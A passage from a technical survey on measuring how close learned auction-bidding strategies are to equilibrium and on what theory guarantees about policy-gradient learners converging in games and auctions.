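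*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) describes exploitability as a policy's performance against its worst-case opponent. That matches the average loss in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Auctions aren't zero-sum, because the bidders' payments go to the seller. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (Naboulsi, 2026) makes them zero-sum by scoring each bidder on its own profit minus its rival's, and notes that this changes the equilibrium. In the running example, the equilibrium bid would rise from half the bidder's value to two-thirds, because winning now also deprives the rival of profit. An exploitability figure therefore applies only to the game whose payoffs were used to compute it. Two bidders who each bid half their value, which is the equilibrium of the real auction, would have an exploitability of 0.042 under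 the altered scoring.

### Strategy distance and scale

Strategy distance, or L2, is the root mean squared difference between the learned bid function and a known equilibrium function, with values drawn from the prior. In the running example, the ex ante utility loss is exactly twice the square of this distance, because a bid b of up to 0.5 earns v²/2 − 2(b − v/2)² against a rival who bids half its value. A bid function with a slope of 0.4 has a distance of 0.058 and a loss of 0.0067.

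In other auctions, the loss can be tiny while the distance is large, which is why Kohring and colleagues report both measures. Take ten bidders with uniform values, who in equilibrium each bid 90% of their value. Suppose one of them bids zero whenever its value is below 0.5. It would almost never win at those values anyway, so it loses only 0.0000044, or 0.05% of its equilibrium payoff. Its strategy distance is 0.18, because its bids are wrong for half of its possible values. The bidder has little incentive to correct the error, and a policy gradient gets almost no signal from those values.

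The ten-bidder auction also shows why losses need scaling. A bidder's expected equilibrium payoff there is 1/110, or about 0.009, compared with 0.167 with two bidders. A loss of 0.001 is therefore 0.6% of the payoff with two bidders and 11% with ten. Pieroth and colleagues also study price competition, where payoffs are ten to fifteen times larger than in their other games, and warn that its losses are not directly comparable with the rest.

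A small strategy distance doesn't guarantee a small loss either, because payoffs can jump. If a rival in a first-price auction always bids 0.5, a bidder with value 1 loses and earns nothing with a bid of 0.49, but wins and earns 0.49 with a bid of 0.51. Measuring strategy distance also requires a known equilibrium, and if there are several, the researcher has to compare the bids with each one.

| Measure | Does a small number certify an approximate equilibrium? |
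|---|---|
| Worst interim loss against learned rivals | Yes, at every value |
| Ex ante loss against learned rivals | Yes, on average over values, if it is small for every bidder |
| NashConv | Yes, because it is at least as large as every bidder's loss |
| Exploitability | Yes, after multiplying by the number of players |
| Loss against equilibrium rivals | No |
| Strategy distance | No |

Each "yes" assumes that the researcher has the true best-response payoff, or at least an upper bound on it.

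### A verifier for auctions with several stages

In a single-round auction, the researcher can estimate the best response by trying many bids at each value. With several stages, a bidder's first bid can affect what everyone observes and therefore what the rivals do next. A best response is then a plan for every situation the bidder might reach. Pieroth and colleagues built a verifier for such games. It holds the rivals' learned strategies fixed and searches for the best plan for one bidder at a time:

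1. It divides the range of signals at each stage into cells and restricts the bidder to a grid of possible bids. Signals include the bidder's value and whatever it has observed so far, such as an earlier price. A plan now assigns one grid bid to each cell, so it is a step function.
2. It draws values for all the bidders and samples the rivals' bids from their learned strategies. It then plays out the auction separately for every bid on the grid, and branches again in the same way at each later stage.
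3. For each cell of the last stage, it averages the simulated payoffs from each bid and picks the bid with the highest average.
4. It moves back one stage and evaluates each bid there, assuming that the bidder follows the chosen bids afterwards. It repeats this until it reaches the first stage.
5. It averages the payoff of the resulting plan over the first-stage cells, weighted by how often each occurred, and subtracts the simulated payoff of the learned strategy. The difference is the estimated utility loss.

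Working backwards makes the search feasible. A single stage with 64 cells and 64 bids has 64⁶⁴ possible step functions, too many to test one by one. But the best bid in one cell doesn't depend on the bids in the others, so the verifier only has to compare 64 averages in each of the 64 cells.

The branching takes the most computation. By default, Pieroth and colleagues use 64 grid points per dimension and 2²¹ initial draws (about 2.1 million). In a two-stage auction, each draw branches into 64² = 4,096 histories, which makes 8.6 billion histories in total before any shortcuts. With four stages, each draw would branch into nearly 17 million, so they reduce the grid to 16 points to fit the calculation onto one graphics card. The calculation takes about two minutes for a two-stage game and about five hours for a four-stage game. The main text gives the default as 2²¹ draws, but *Technical Appendix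 for Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions* (Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler, 2025) gives it as 2²³, four times as many.

### Two errors and a limit theorem

The verifier's estimate contains two errors that usually push in opposite directions. Discretisation error arises because the best step function may earn less than the best unrestricted strategy, which makes the estimated loss too low. Simulation error arises because the verifier only has averages over a finite number of draws. It picks the bid with the highest average in each cell, which favours bids that happened to be lucky, so it tends to overestimate the best-response payoff. Apart from noise in the learned strategy's own simulated payoff,

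estimated loss = true loss − discretisation error + simulation error.

The estimated loss can be negative, although the true loss cannot, because a learned bid function is smooth and can earn more than every step function on the grid. In the running example, if the verifier uses 64 cells and bids in steps of 1/64, the best step function earns about 0.00004 less than the equilibrium strategy. With unlimited simulation, a bidder at equilibrium would therefore have an estimated loss of about −0.00004. With 16 cells and steps of 1/16, the shortfall rises to about 0.0007.

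Simulation noise is of a similar size. A bidder's payoff in one play of the running example has a standard deviation of about 0.19, so its average over 2²¹ auctions has a standard error of about 0.00013, and an estimated loss of 0.0001 is indistinguishable from zero. Extra stages also leave fewer draws for each estimate. A single-stage auction has about 33,000 draws for each of the 64 value cells, but if bidders also observe the first-stage price, the second stage has 4,096 combinations of value and price, with about 500 draws each on average.

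Pieroth and colleagues prove that if the number of simulations goes to infinity and the grid then becomes infinitely fine, the verifier's estimated loss is at least as large as the true loss relative to all deterministic, Lipschitz continuous strategies. A strategy is Lipschitz continuous if a change in the signal changes the bid by at most a fixed multiple of that amount, which excludes sudden jumps. They consider the restriction mild, since neural networks satisfy it and a deterministic strategy can usually earn as much as a randomised one.

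The order of the two limits matters because refining the grid without adding simulations leaves fewer draws per cell and increases the simulation error. The abstract of the journal version, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equilibrium Computation in Multistage Auctions and Contests*, describes the result as a proof that the error decreases with finer grids and larger samples. However, the theorem gives no rate, so it doesn't bound the error of the estimate from 64 grid points and 2²¹ draws.

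### Where the theorem does not cover auctions

The proof requires signals and payoffs to be continuous in the players' actions, and rivals' strategies to be Lipschitz continuous. Auctions of indivisible goods violate the condition on payoffs because payoffs jump at the winning threshold. They can also violate the condition on signals, because the first-stage winner changes at the same point. Pieroth and Sandholm (2024), in *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions*, state that the theorem does not apply directly to auctions.

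Pieroth and colleagues use a game with a leader and a follower to show how the method can fail without such conditions. The follower sees the leader's action and responds with 1 if it is √2 and with −1 otherwise. The leader's payoff is the number the follower chooses, so the leader's best action is √2, which earns 1. A grid of fractions never contains √2, however fine it is, so the verifier always estimates the leader's best payoff as −1. If the leader plays 1, its true loss is 2 but its estimated loss is 0.

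This follower's strategy is much stranger than anything a neural network would learn, and the jump in an auction's payoff is usually less harmful. In the running example, the rival's bids are spread continuously between 0 and 0.5, so the expected payoff changes smoothly even though the payoff in each single auction jumps. If many of the rival's bids were bunched at one point, the grid might not contain the bid just above it, but the bidder could use the next grid point up, which wins at least as often and costs at most 1/64 more. No argument this simple covers auctions with several stages, where a small change in the first bid can change who wins, what everyone observes and how the rivals bid afterwards.

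Pieroth and colleagues checked the verifier on one auction, the two-stage first-price sale with three bidders. All the bidders played the known equilibrium, so the true loss was zero. The verifier strongly overestimated the loss when it used few simulations. With enough simulations, the estimate turned negative because of discretisation error, and it moved towards zero as the grid became finer. This behaviour would follow from the theorem if it applied. However, the test used smooth equilibrium strategies, for which the jumps matter least.

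Their price competition is a harder test. A leader sets a price, a follower sees it and sets its own, and the firm with the lower price makes the sale, with ties going to the follower. When the leader's price is above the follower's cost, the follower usually does best to match it exactly, but a grid of prices rarely contains that exact price. The PPO follower lost 0.0435 against a leader who played the equilibrium, but the verifier estimated its loss against the learned leader at −0.0031. The learned leader's prices were very close to equilibrium, so the verifier probably missed most of the follower's loss. A loss of 0.0435 is under 2% of the follower's expected payoff of 2.27, but the example shows that a negative estimate doesn't rule out a real loss.

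Researchers can also restore continuity by changing the game. In the smoothed auctions of Kohring and colleagues, each bidder's share of the object rises continuously with its bid. A test on the smoothed auction then requires a separate bound on how much smoothing changes payoffs. According to Pieroth and Sandholm, such a bound exists for single-object auctions with independent priors.

### Lower and upper bounds on the loss

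Finding a deviation that earns 0.01 more proves that the loss is at least 0.01. To certify an approximate equilibrium, a researcher must instead prove that no deviation increases the payoff by more than ε.

A trained best response gives only a lower bound on exploitability. The researcher freezes the rivals' strategies, trains a new learner against them, and measures how much more it earns than the original bidder. Calculating an exact best response requires going through the whole game tree, so Timbers and colleagues developed a version of this method that combines reinforcement learning with search. In small games, its results converged to the exact exploitability. If the new learner finds no improvement, the original strategy may be close to a best response, or the learner may have failed to find a better strategy.

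Naboulsi measured how much exploitability PPO learners miss in small common-value auctions, where the object is worth the same to both bidders but neither knows its value. He mixed an equilibrium strategy with random play to create strategies whose exploitability he could calculate exactly, then trained the learners against them.

| Signals per bidder | Exact exploitability | Estimate from trained best responses |
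|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.903 |
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.184 | 0.157 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.028 |

The estimates were accurate for strategies far from equilibrium but too low for those close to it. According to Naboulsi, they are reliable down to about 0.04 with one signal per bidder and about 0.10 with three. He therefore describes his results for a much larger auction, with eight signals per bidder, as a lower bound and "not a Nash certificate".

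With any finite grid, the multi-stage verifier can also underestimate the true loss. Without simulation noise it can't overestimate it, because every step function is a strategy the bidder could play. Its search is more systematic than that of a trained learner, which can get stuck at a poor strategy however long it trains. The verifier tries every bid on the grid in every cell, and where the theorem applies, refining the grid eventually reveals any gain available to a continuous strategy.

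For single-round auctions, researchers have derived upper bounds that hold without taking a limit. Checking individual values, however many, cannot rule out a larger loss between them, so *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification* (2018) bounds the loss over whole intervals of values. For a fixed bid, the expected payoff is the value times the chance of winning, minus the expected payment. If values are independent, this is a straight line in the bidder's value. The best-response payoff at each value is the highest of these lines, so it forms a convex curve, which between any two values lies on or below the straight line joining its endpoints. In the running example, the best-response payoff is 0.32 at a value of 0.8 and 0.405 at 0.9. At 0.85 it therefore cannot exceed 0.3625, and the actual payoff is 0.3613. Pieroth and Sandholm point out that the theory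 behind this method leaves out the errors from simulating payoffs and from searching for the best response at the endpoints.

Pieroth and Sandholm's own bounds include those errors. They search a grid of bids using N sampled auctions, then add a margin that covers, with high probability, the sampling noise and any better bid between the grid points. In each sampled auction, the bidder's payoff jumps at the highest rival bid. The margin depends on how tightly these jumps cluster, because if only a few fall within any short range of bids, moving to a nearby grid point changes the average payoff very little. The method therefore requires bids to change neither too quickly nor too slowly with a bidder's value, since a nearly flat bid function would bunch many bids together. For first-price auctions with independent values, the margin shrinks as 1/√N, up to logarithmic factors, so halving it takes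 about four times as many samples.

With independent values, Pieroth and Sandholm's bound holds at the interim stage, for every value the bidder might have. When values are related, the distribution of rivals' values depends on the bidder's own value, and the sample almost never contains two auctions in which the bidder has exactly the same value. Pieroth and Sandholm therefore group similar values together and obtain only an ex ante bound, which is weaker when the rivals' distribution varies a lot within a group. Balcan and colleagues had earlier claimed an ex ante guarantee for truthful bidders with related values, but withdrew it after Pieroth and Sandholm pointed out that the argument did not account for deviations that depend on the bidder's value.

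No method can verify equilibria quickly in every auction unless P = NP. According to Pieroth and colleagues, Cai and Papadimitriou's hardness result covers checking an equilibrium as well as finding one, and verifying even an approximate equilibrium is NP-hard when bidders have private information. But in a finite game without private information, a computer can check a Nash equilibrium in polynomial time. Hardness results describe how computing time grows with the size of the game, so they don't rule out checking a two-stage auction in two minutes. However, they make it unlikely that anyone will find a general verifier whose running time doesn't grow steeply.

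### Threats that are never tested

Even a perfect verifier of this kind would show only that the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. In games with several stages, some Nash equilibria depend on threats that a player would not want to carry out. Economists often exclude these equilibria by requiring each player's strategy to be optimal in every situation, including those that never occur in equilibrium.

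The price competition has such an equilibrium. If the follower always matches the leader's price, whatever its own cost, the leader can't make a sale at any price, so it loses nothing by setting a price of 2. Matching that price is the follower's best response, because costs lie between 0 and 1. Both firms therefore have zero utility loss, which a perfect verifier would confirm. But if the leader instead set a price of 0.3, a follower with a cost of 0.9 would lose 0.6 on every unit by matching, and would do better to let the leader have the sale.

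Utility loss doesn't detect this because it weights each situation by how often it occurs. The follower's plan for a price of 0.3 adds nothing to its utility loss as long as the leader never sets that price. The verifier does test low prices for the leader, but it holds the follower's learned response fixed and doesn't check whether that response is sensible. Pieroth and colleagues limit their claims to Nash equilibrium partly because theorists still disagree about how to define the stricter concepts for games with continuous signals and actions.

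## What theory says about policy gradients in games in general

Independent policy-gradient learners provably fail to reach equilibrium in some games. Researchers have proved convergence for games with certain structures, and for learners that start close enough to a suitable equilibrium. Most of these proofs assume learners much simpler than the neural networks used in simulated auctions.

### A spiral in matching pennies

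In matching pennies, players A and B each show heads or tails. B wins 1 from A if the coins match, and A wins 1 from B if they differ. Let θ be A's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, and let φ be the same for B. B's expected payoff is θφ and A's is −θφ. The only equilibrium is θ = φ = 0, where each player shows heads with probability 1/2.

The gradient of A's payoff with respect to θ is −φ, and the gradient of B's payoff with respect to φ is θ. If both players update at once with learning rate η, then

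θ ← θ − ηφ and φ ← φ + ηθ.

With η = 0.1 and a start at θ = 0.2, φ = 0, the strategies develop as follows.

| Step | θ (player A) | φ (player B) | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.000 | 0.200 |
| 16 | −0.005 | 0.217 | 0.217 |
| 32 | −0.234 | −0.011 | 0.235 |
| 47 | −0.007 | −0.253 | 0.253 |
| 63 | 0.274 | −0.001 | 0.274 |

The players circle the equilibrium and end each circuit further out. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) shows that each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η². A lower learning rate only slows the spiral. With η = 0.01, a circuit takes about 630 steps and adds 3% to the distance, compared with 37% when η = 0.1. Since θ and φ must stay between −1 and 1, the players in the table reach those limits after about 330 steps and then keep circling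 near them. If B instead waits for A's new strategy before each update, the players stop spiraling outward but still don't converge.

Noise does not cause this, because both players use exact gradients. According to *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017), step size does not cause it either. The paper studies a broad family of learning rules in continuous time, where steps are infinitely small. It shows that in any two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that gives every action a positive probability, almost every path keeps returning arbitrarily close to its starting point.

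### Last iterate and time average

The last iterate is the strategy a player holds at the end of training, and the time average is the mean of all the strategies it held during training. The two can differ widely in matching pennies. Once the players circle near the limits, their time averages are close to a 50-50 mix of heads and tails, but at every moment at least one player shows one side with a probability above 85%, which its opponent could exploit.

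Many classical guarantees concern only the time average of play. They apply to no-regret learning, in which a player's average payoff approaches that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. When all players learn this way, the time average of their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are joint distributions of play in which no player would gain by switching to a fixed strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's marginal distribution is then a Nash equilibrium strategy. In other games, the set can be much larger than the set of Nash equilibria. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite an example of a coarse correlated equilibrium in which players use only strictly dominated strategies, which are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do.

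Auction researchers normally keep the final networks from training, so they need a last-iterate guarantee. Averaging the networks' parameters would not help, because a network with averaged parameters doesn't compute the average of the original bid functions.

Some theorems instead bound the average utility loss over a training run. If the average is at most ε, at least one set of strategies from the run is an ε-equilibrium. That set may not be the last one, so a researcher would have to save strategies during training and test them to find it.

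### Equilibria that repel learners

In matching pennies, the learners at least circle around the equilibrium. In *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019) found games in which even the time average of the learners' policies is not an equilibrium. In a linear quadratic game, several players control one system. Its next state is a linear function of its current state and the players' controls, and each player has its own quadratic cost. Each player's policy sets its control as a linear function of the state.

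Mazumdar and colleagues prove that the players' gradients are all zero only at a Nash equilibrium, so the learners cannot get stuck anywhere else. But the equilibrium may be a saddle point, which attracts the learners from some directions and repels them in others. In that case, gradient learners that start at random will almost surely fail to converge to it, even if they start very close and use exact gradients.

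In one of their examples, with a learning rate of 0.05, a small error in the most strongly attracting direction shrinks by more than half at each step, while an error in the most strongly repelling direction grows by about 1%. Training can therefore appear to converge before the players drift away from the equilibrium. The players ended up in a cycle, and their time-averaged strategies did not match the equilibrium either.

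Mazumdar and colleagues tested how common such games are by drawing 1,000 random two-player games for each of many settings of the cost and control parameters. Depending on the setting, between 0% and 25% of the games had a saddle-point equilibrium. These percentages depend on how they drew the games, and one whole range of settings produced no counterexamples. Still, because the failure appeared in randomly drawn games, it doesn't require a carefully constructed one.

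### Games that defeat every learning rule of a certain kind

Other learning rules can fail too. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) prove that no deterministic rule reaches equilibrium from every starting point in every game if the players' next strategies depend only on their current ones and vary continuously with them. Their counterexample is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. The space of all strategies has no hole, and a continuous motion cannot shrink such a space onto a loop, so some starting points never lead to equilibrium. For slightly altered versions of the game, with payoffs between 0 and 1, the same holds for ε-equilibria with ε up to about 0.09.

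Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that the exact result relies on a game with numerical coincidences that almost no game has, and on a strict definition of convergence. Without those conditions, a trivial rule always works: pick one equilibrium and move straight towards it. But the players would have to know the equilibrium already, and computing one is believed to be intractable in general. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no rule with efficiently computable steps can reach equilibrium in all games.

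Neither result rules out convergence in a particular game. The theorem also doesn't cover REINFORCE, whose updates are random, and Milionis and colleagues note that some random rules reach approximate equilibria almost surely. But a proof that policy gradients converge will probably have to use some special property of the game.

### Monotonicity and the Minty condition

Two such properties are monotonicity and the weaker Minty condition. Stack all the players' strategy parameters into one vector x, and let v(x) contain the gradient of each player's payoff with respect to its own parameters. Independent gradient learners then follow x ← x + ηv(x). A game is monotone if

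⟨v(x) − v(y), x − y⟩ ≤ 0 for all x and y,

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product, which is negative when two vectors point in broadly opposite directions. With a single player, this means that the payoff is concave. With several, it also limits how strongly the players' reactions to one another can amplify a change.

The Minty condition compares each point only with an equilibrium x*:

⟨v(x), x − x*⟩ ≤ 0 for all x.

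This condition means that the joint gradient never points away from x*. Every monotone game with an equilibrium satisfies it. This follows from setting y = x* in the first formula and using ⟨v(x*), x − x*⟩ ≤ 0, which holds because no player can gain by leaving x*.

These conditions matter because of what one step does to the squared distance from equilibrium:

|x + ηv(x) − x*|² = |x − x*|² + 2η⟨v(x), x − x*⟩ + η²|v(x)|².

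Under the Minty condition, the middle term is never positive. If it is negative enough, it outweighs the last term at a low learning rate, and every step brings the players closer to equilibrium. In matching pennies, the middle term is −φθ + θφ = 0, so the game is monotone but not strictly monotone, and the last term causes the spiral.

Plain gradient learning thus needs a stronger condition, such as a middle product of at most −μ|x − x*|² for some positive μ. For example, subtracting a penalty of 0.1θ² from A's payoff and 0.1φ² from B's gives μ = 0.2. With η = 0.1, each step then multiplies the squared distance to equilibrium by 0.97 instead of 1.01, so the players converge. These penalties don't move the equilibrium here because it is at θ = φ = 0, but in most games they would. *NashPG* (2025) instead penalises distance from a reference policy and updates that reference during training,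 but its practical version has no formal convergence guarantee.

The extragradient method changes the learning rule rather than the game. Each player takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient from its original position. In matching pennies with a step size of η = 0.1, each update multiplies the squared distance to equilibrium by 0.99. Gidel and colleagues explain that the method converges in monotone games without averaging the iterates when gradients are exact. Related "optimistic" methods have similar guarantees. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) proves that one such method reaches an ε-equilibrium in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors. Standard REINFORCE and PPO don't take these extra steps.

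Neither condition is necessary for convergence. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, construct a zero-sum game that has two actions per player and a unique equilibrium but violates the Minty condition. The extragradient method still converged when they ran it on this game. This matters for auctions because both conditions fail in the first-price auction, as Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener (2026) note in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games*.

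### Potential games

In a potential game, whenever one player alone changes its strategy, its payoff changes by the same amount as a single function shared by all players, called the potential. The gradient of each player's payoff with respect to its own strategy therefore equals the gradient of the potential with respect to that strategy, so independent learners jointly perform gradient ascent on the potential. With exact gradients and small enough steps, the potential keeps rising and the players cannot cycle.

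Matching pennies has no potential function. If both coins start on heads and the players take turns switching, with A going first, each switch raises the switching player's payoff by 2. A potential function would have to rise by the same amount each time, for a total of 8 after four switches. But both coins then show heads again, so its value would have to be the same as at the start.

*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to games with several states, where actions affect both current payoffs and the next state. The players use tabular policies, which store a separate probability for every action in every state. With such policies, if no small change to a player's own policy improves their payoff, no large change does either. Every point where the potential levels off is therefore a Nash equilibrium,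 and gradient ascent finds an approximate equilibrium.

Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, modify the update so that the guarantee no longer depends explicitly on the number of states. They also replace the table with a linear function of chosen features, which makes very large games feasible. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) drops the assumption that players see the whole state, and *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (2026) analyses policy gradients in linear-quadratic games that nearly have a potential.

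None of this ensures a good equilibrium. If several exist, gradient ascent may stop at one that is worse for everyone.

### Zero-sum games with unequal learning rates

Daskalakis and colleagues prove that REINFORCE can reach equilibrium between two players with opposed interests if one learns much faster than the other, even though such games have no potential function that both players' updates increase. The proof covers games with finitely many states and actions, where the players use tabular policies with some random exploration.

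Suppose that in matching pennies, B's learning rate is 10,000 times A's. Whenever A leans towards heads, B quickly moves to heads, which pushes A back. A's probability of playing heads therefore stays within about 0.01 of 1/2, while B keeps swinging between heads and tails. The general theorem likewise covers only the slower player's strategies, whose average loss over the run is at most ε. A researcher can get good strategies for both players by training a second time with the learning rates swapped.

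The theorem requires the players' learning rates to be very different. The slower rate is proportional to ε^10.5 and the faster to ε^6, so for ε = 0.1 the ratio is about 1 to 32,000, ignoring constants. The players must also agree in advance on who learns slowly, which competing firms are unlikely to do.

### Convergence from nearby

Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria*, place conditions on the equilibrium instead of the game. They call an equilibrium stable if the Minty inequality holds strictly at every other point close to it. Tabular learners that start near enough to a stable equilibrium and take small, gradually decreasing steps converge to it with a probability as close to 1 as desired. This last-iterate guarantee holds for any number of players and for REINFORCE as well as exact gradients.

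The result is only local because the game may have other equilibria or cycles that attract learners from further away, and because an unlucky series of gradient estimates can make even nearby learners move away from the equilibrium. The theorem also does not give the size of the neighbourhood in a particular game, so it cannot explain why learners with arbitrary starting strategies would end up near equilibrium.

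### Exact gradients, sampled gradients and PPO

The guarantees differ in the gradients they assume and in which strategies they cover.

| Source | Exact gradients | Sampled gradients | Strategies covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues | about 1/ε² updates | about 1/ε⁶ updates | at least one set from the run |
| Ding and colleagues | about 1/ε² updates | about 1/ε⁵ samples | the run on average |
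| Daskalakis and colleagues | – | polynomial in 1/ε | the slower player's, on average |
| Giannou and colleagues | distance shrinks geometrically | distance shrinks as n^(−1/4) after n episodes with REINFORCE | the last iterate, from nearby |

Giannou and colleagues' rates apply to equilibria that satisfy a somewhat stronger condition than stability. Sampling makes all the guarantees much weaker. Under Leonardos and colleagues' bound, reducing ε by a factor of 10 takes 100 times as many updates with exact gradients and a million times as many with sampled ones. Under Giannou and colleagues' rate for REINFORCE, halving the distance to equilibrium takes 16 times as many episodes. These are upper bounds, so actual training may be much faster.

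No comparable proof appears to exist for several PPO learners with neural networks. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) states that independent PPO has no general guarantee of reaching a Nash equilibrium when policies are non-linear and players update at the same time. A network shares parameters across states, so an update that improves the action in one state can worsen the action in another, and training may stop at a policy that is not a best response. Because PPO uses clipping and takes repeated steps on one batch, its updates also do not follow the payoff gradient exactly.

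The closest result is for a related method with a clipped objective. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) proves that learners using this method and updating one after another reach an approximate Nash equilibrium in cooperative games, where all players share one payoff. Bidders in simulated auctions, by contrast, have competing interests and usually update at the same time.

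## Convergence proofs for gradient learning in auctions

Gradient learning provably reaches equilibrium in first-price auctions when all bidders share one bid function and update it separately at every value. When bidders with private values each learn independently by gradient ascent, the available guarantee covers only their average behaviour over a whole training run. No theorem covers neural networks trained with REINFORCE or PPO.

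### Where the Minty condition fails

The Minty condition requires that the joint gradient never point away from equilibrium. *On the Convergence of Learning Algorithms in Bayesian Auction Games* shows that second-price auctions satisfy it, because the gradient never moves a bid away from the bidder's value, whatever the rivals do. First-price auctions violate it, as an example from Bichler and colleagues shows when adapted to the running example. Suppose both bidders bid 0.8v for values v up to 0.5, and 0.4 + 0.2(v − 0.5) for higher values. They then bid more than the equilibrium bid of v/2 at every value strictly between 0 and 1.

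A bidder with value 0.8 bids 0.46, above its equilibrium bid of 0.40, but would still gain by bidding slightly more. Rivals with values between 0.5 and 1 all bid within the narrow range from 0.4 to 0.5, so raising the bid by 0.01 beats another 5% of rivals. Each extra win is worth 0.34, which adds 0.017 to the expected payoff, while the higher price costs only 0.008. The gradient therefore pushes bids further from equilibrium at every value between 0.5 and 1. At values below 0.5 it pulls bids back down, but the upward push is stronger overall, so the strategy distance initially grows from its starting value of 0.087.

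The condition fails even for bid functions arbitrarily close to equilibrium. This also rules out local arguments like Giannou and colleagues', which need the same inequality to hold near the equilibrium.

In simulations, the failure does not prevent convergence. *On the Convergence of Learning Algorithms in Bayesian Auction Games* follows the gradient for bid functions made of two straight pieces, one for values below 0.5 and one for values above. Every path leads to the equilibrium, though some move away from it for a while first. The paper also proves that a gradient method in the first-price auction can converge only to the equilibrium, as long as bids keep rising with value at some minimum rate. The proof does not establish that the learners converge.

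### Time averages and coarse correlated equilibria

One way around the problem is to ask only about the time average of play. If a bidder stores a separate probability for every bid at every value, its expected payoff is linear in those probabilities, and gradient ascent with suitable step sizes is a no-regret method. When all bidders learn this way, their average play approaches the set of Bayesian coarse correlated equilibria. Ahunbay and Bichler (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria*, define such an equilibrium as a probability distribution over combinations of bid functions, one for each bidder, with

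E[payoff from the bidder's own bid at value v] ≥ E[payoff from always bidding b at value v]

for every bidder, every value v and every fixed bid b. The bidders' strategies may be correlated, which can happen without any agreement because learners respond to one another over time.

This guarantee is useful only if the set is small. Ahunbay and Bichler cite an example by Feldman and colleagues in which it is large. Two bidders in a first-price auction both value the object at 1, and both know this. In the only Nash equilibrium they bid 1 and earn nothing. Suppose instead that they always submit identical bids, and that the common bid is at most b with probability 1/(e(1 − b)), for b between 0 and 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. Each bidder wins half the time and expects 1/e, or about 0.37. A bidder who switches to a fixed bid b in that range wins whenever the common bid is lower, and so expects

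(1 − b) · 1/(e(1 − b)) = 1/e.

No fixed bid does better, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The seller receives about 0.26 on average instead of 1.

When values are private, the size of the set of coarse correlated equilibria depends on the auction format and the prior. Ahunbay and Bichler measured it with a linear program that finds the coarse correlated equilibrium whose bids lie furthest from the equilibrium bid function. Distance here is the expected squared difference between the two (the squared Wasserstein-2 distance). If this furthest equilibrium is close to the bid function, all no-regret learners must end up close to it on average.

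With 21 possible values and 21 possible bids, two bidders have more than 10⁵⁵ pairs of bid functions, too many for a computer to handle. Ahunbay and Bichler therefore dropped some constraints, which left a program with on the order of 21⁴ (194,000) variables. Dropping constraints can only overstate the worst distance. In all-pay auctions, the worst distance fell roughly in proportion to the grid spacing. In first-price auctions, it fell only when the prior's cumulative distribution function was concave, meaning that low values are at least as likely as high ones.

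This difference arises from pooling, where bidders with different values submit the same bid. If two bidders always bid zero, each wins half the time, so a bidder with value v expects v/2. The relevant comparison is the bidder's payoff from winning every time at the equilibrium price.

| F(v) | Shape | Equilibrium bid at value 0.8 | Payoff from certain win at that bid | Payoff from pooling at zero |
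|---|---|---|---|---|
| √v | concave | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| v (uniform) | straight | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| v² | convex | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

When F is convex, high values are common, so competition is strong and equilibrium bids are high. A bidder in the pool would then lose by switching to its equilibrium bid, even if that bid always won. A pool that always bid zero would still break down, because a bidder could win every auction by bidding slightly more. Varying the common bid, as in the example with known values, can remove that incentive. For non-concave priors, Ahunbay and Bichler construct coarse correlated equilibria in which bidders with high values pool in a correlated way. They conclude that no-regret learning alone cannot rule out collusion in first-price auctions.

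They also prove that, in the continuous all-pay auction, the equilibrium is the only coarse correlated equilibrium in which all bidders use the same bid function and bids never fall as value rises, subject to some smoothness conditions. For the first-price auction, they must also assume either that the prior F is strictly concave or that bids strictly increase with value. They know of no learning algorithm that guarantees strictly increasing bids, and many realistic priors, including Gaussian ones, are not concave.

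The all-pay result leads to a guarantee for Hedge, an algorithm in which each bid's probability grows exponentially with the total payoff it would have earned so far. In each round the learner draws one bid for every value, then scores all its possible bids against rivals who use the resulting bid function. If F(v) = v^α and the grid has spacing 1/n, the learner's time-averaged strategy ends up within about 1/n of equilibrium when α is at least 1, and within about 1/n^α otherwise, ignoring logarithmic factors. This proof covers only a shared bid function. The linear programs also allow bidders to differ, so they support the same conclusion for separate no-regret learners, but only numerically and on coarse grids.

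### Semicoarse equilibria for gradient learners

No-regret learning is a broad class, and gradient ascent satisfies stronger conditions than the class requires. Bürgermeister and colleagues use this to define a smaller set, the Bayesian semicoarse correlated equilibria. The definition requires more kinds of deviation to be unprofitable. At each value, a deviation shifts probability from bid a to bid a′ at the rate

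d(a′, a) = Q(a′, a) + q(a′),

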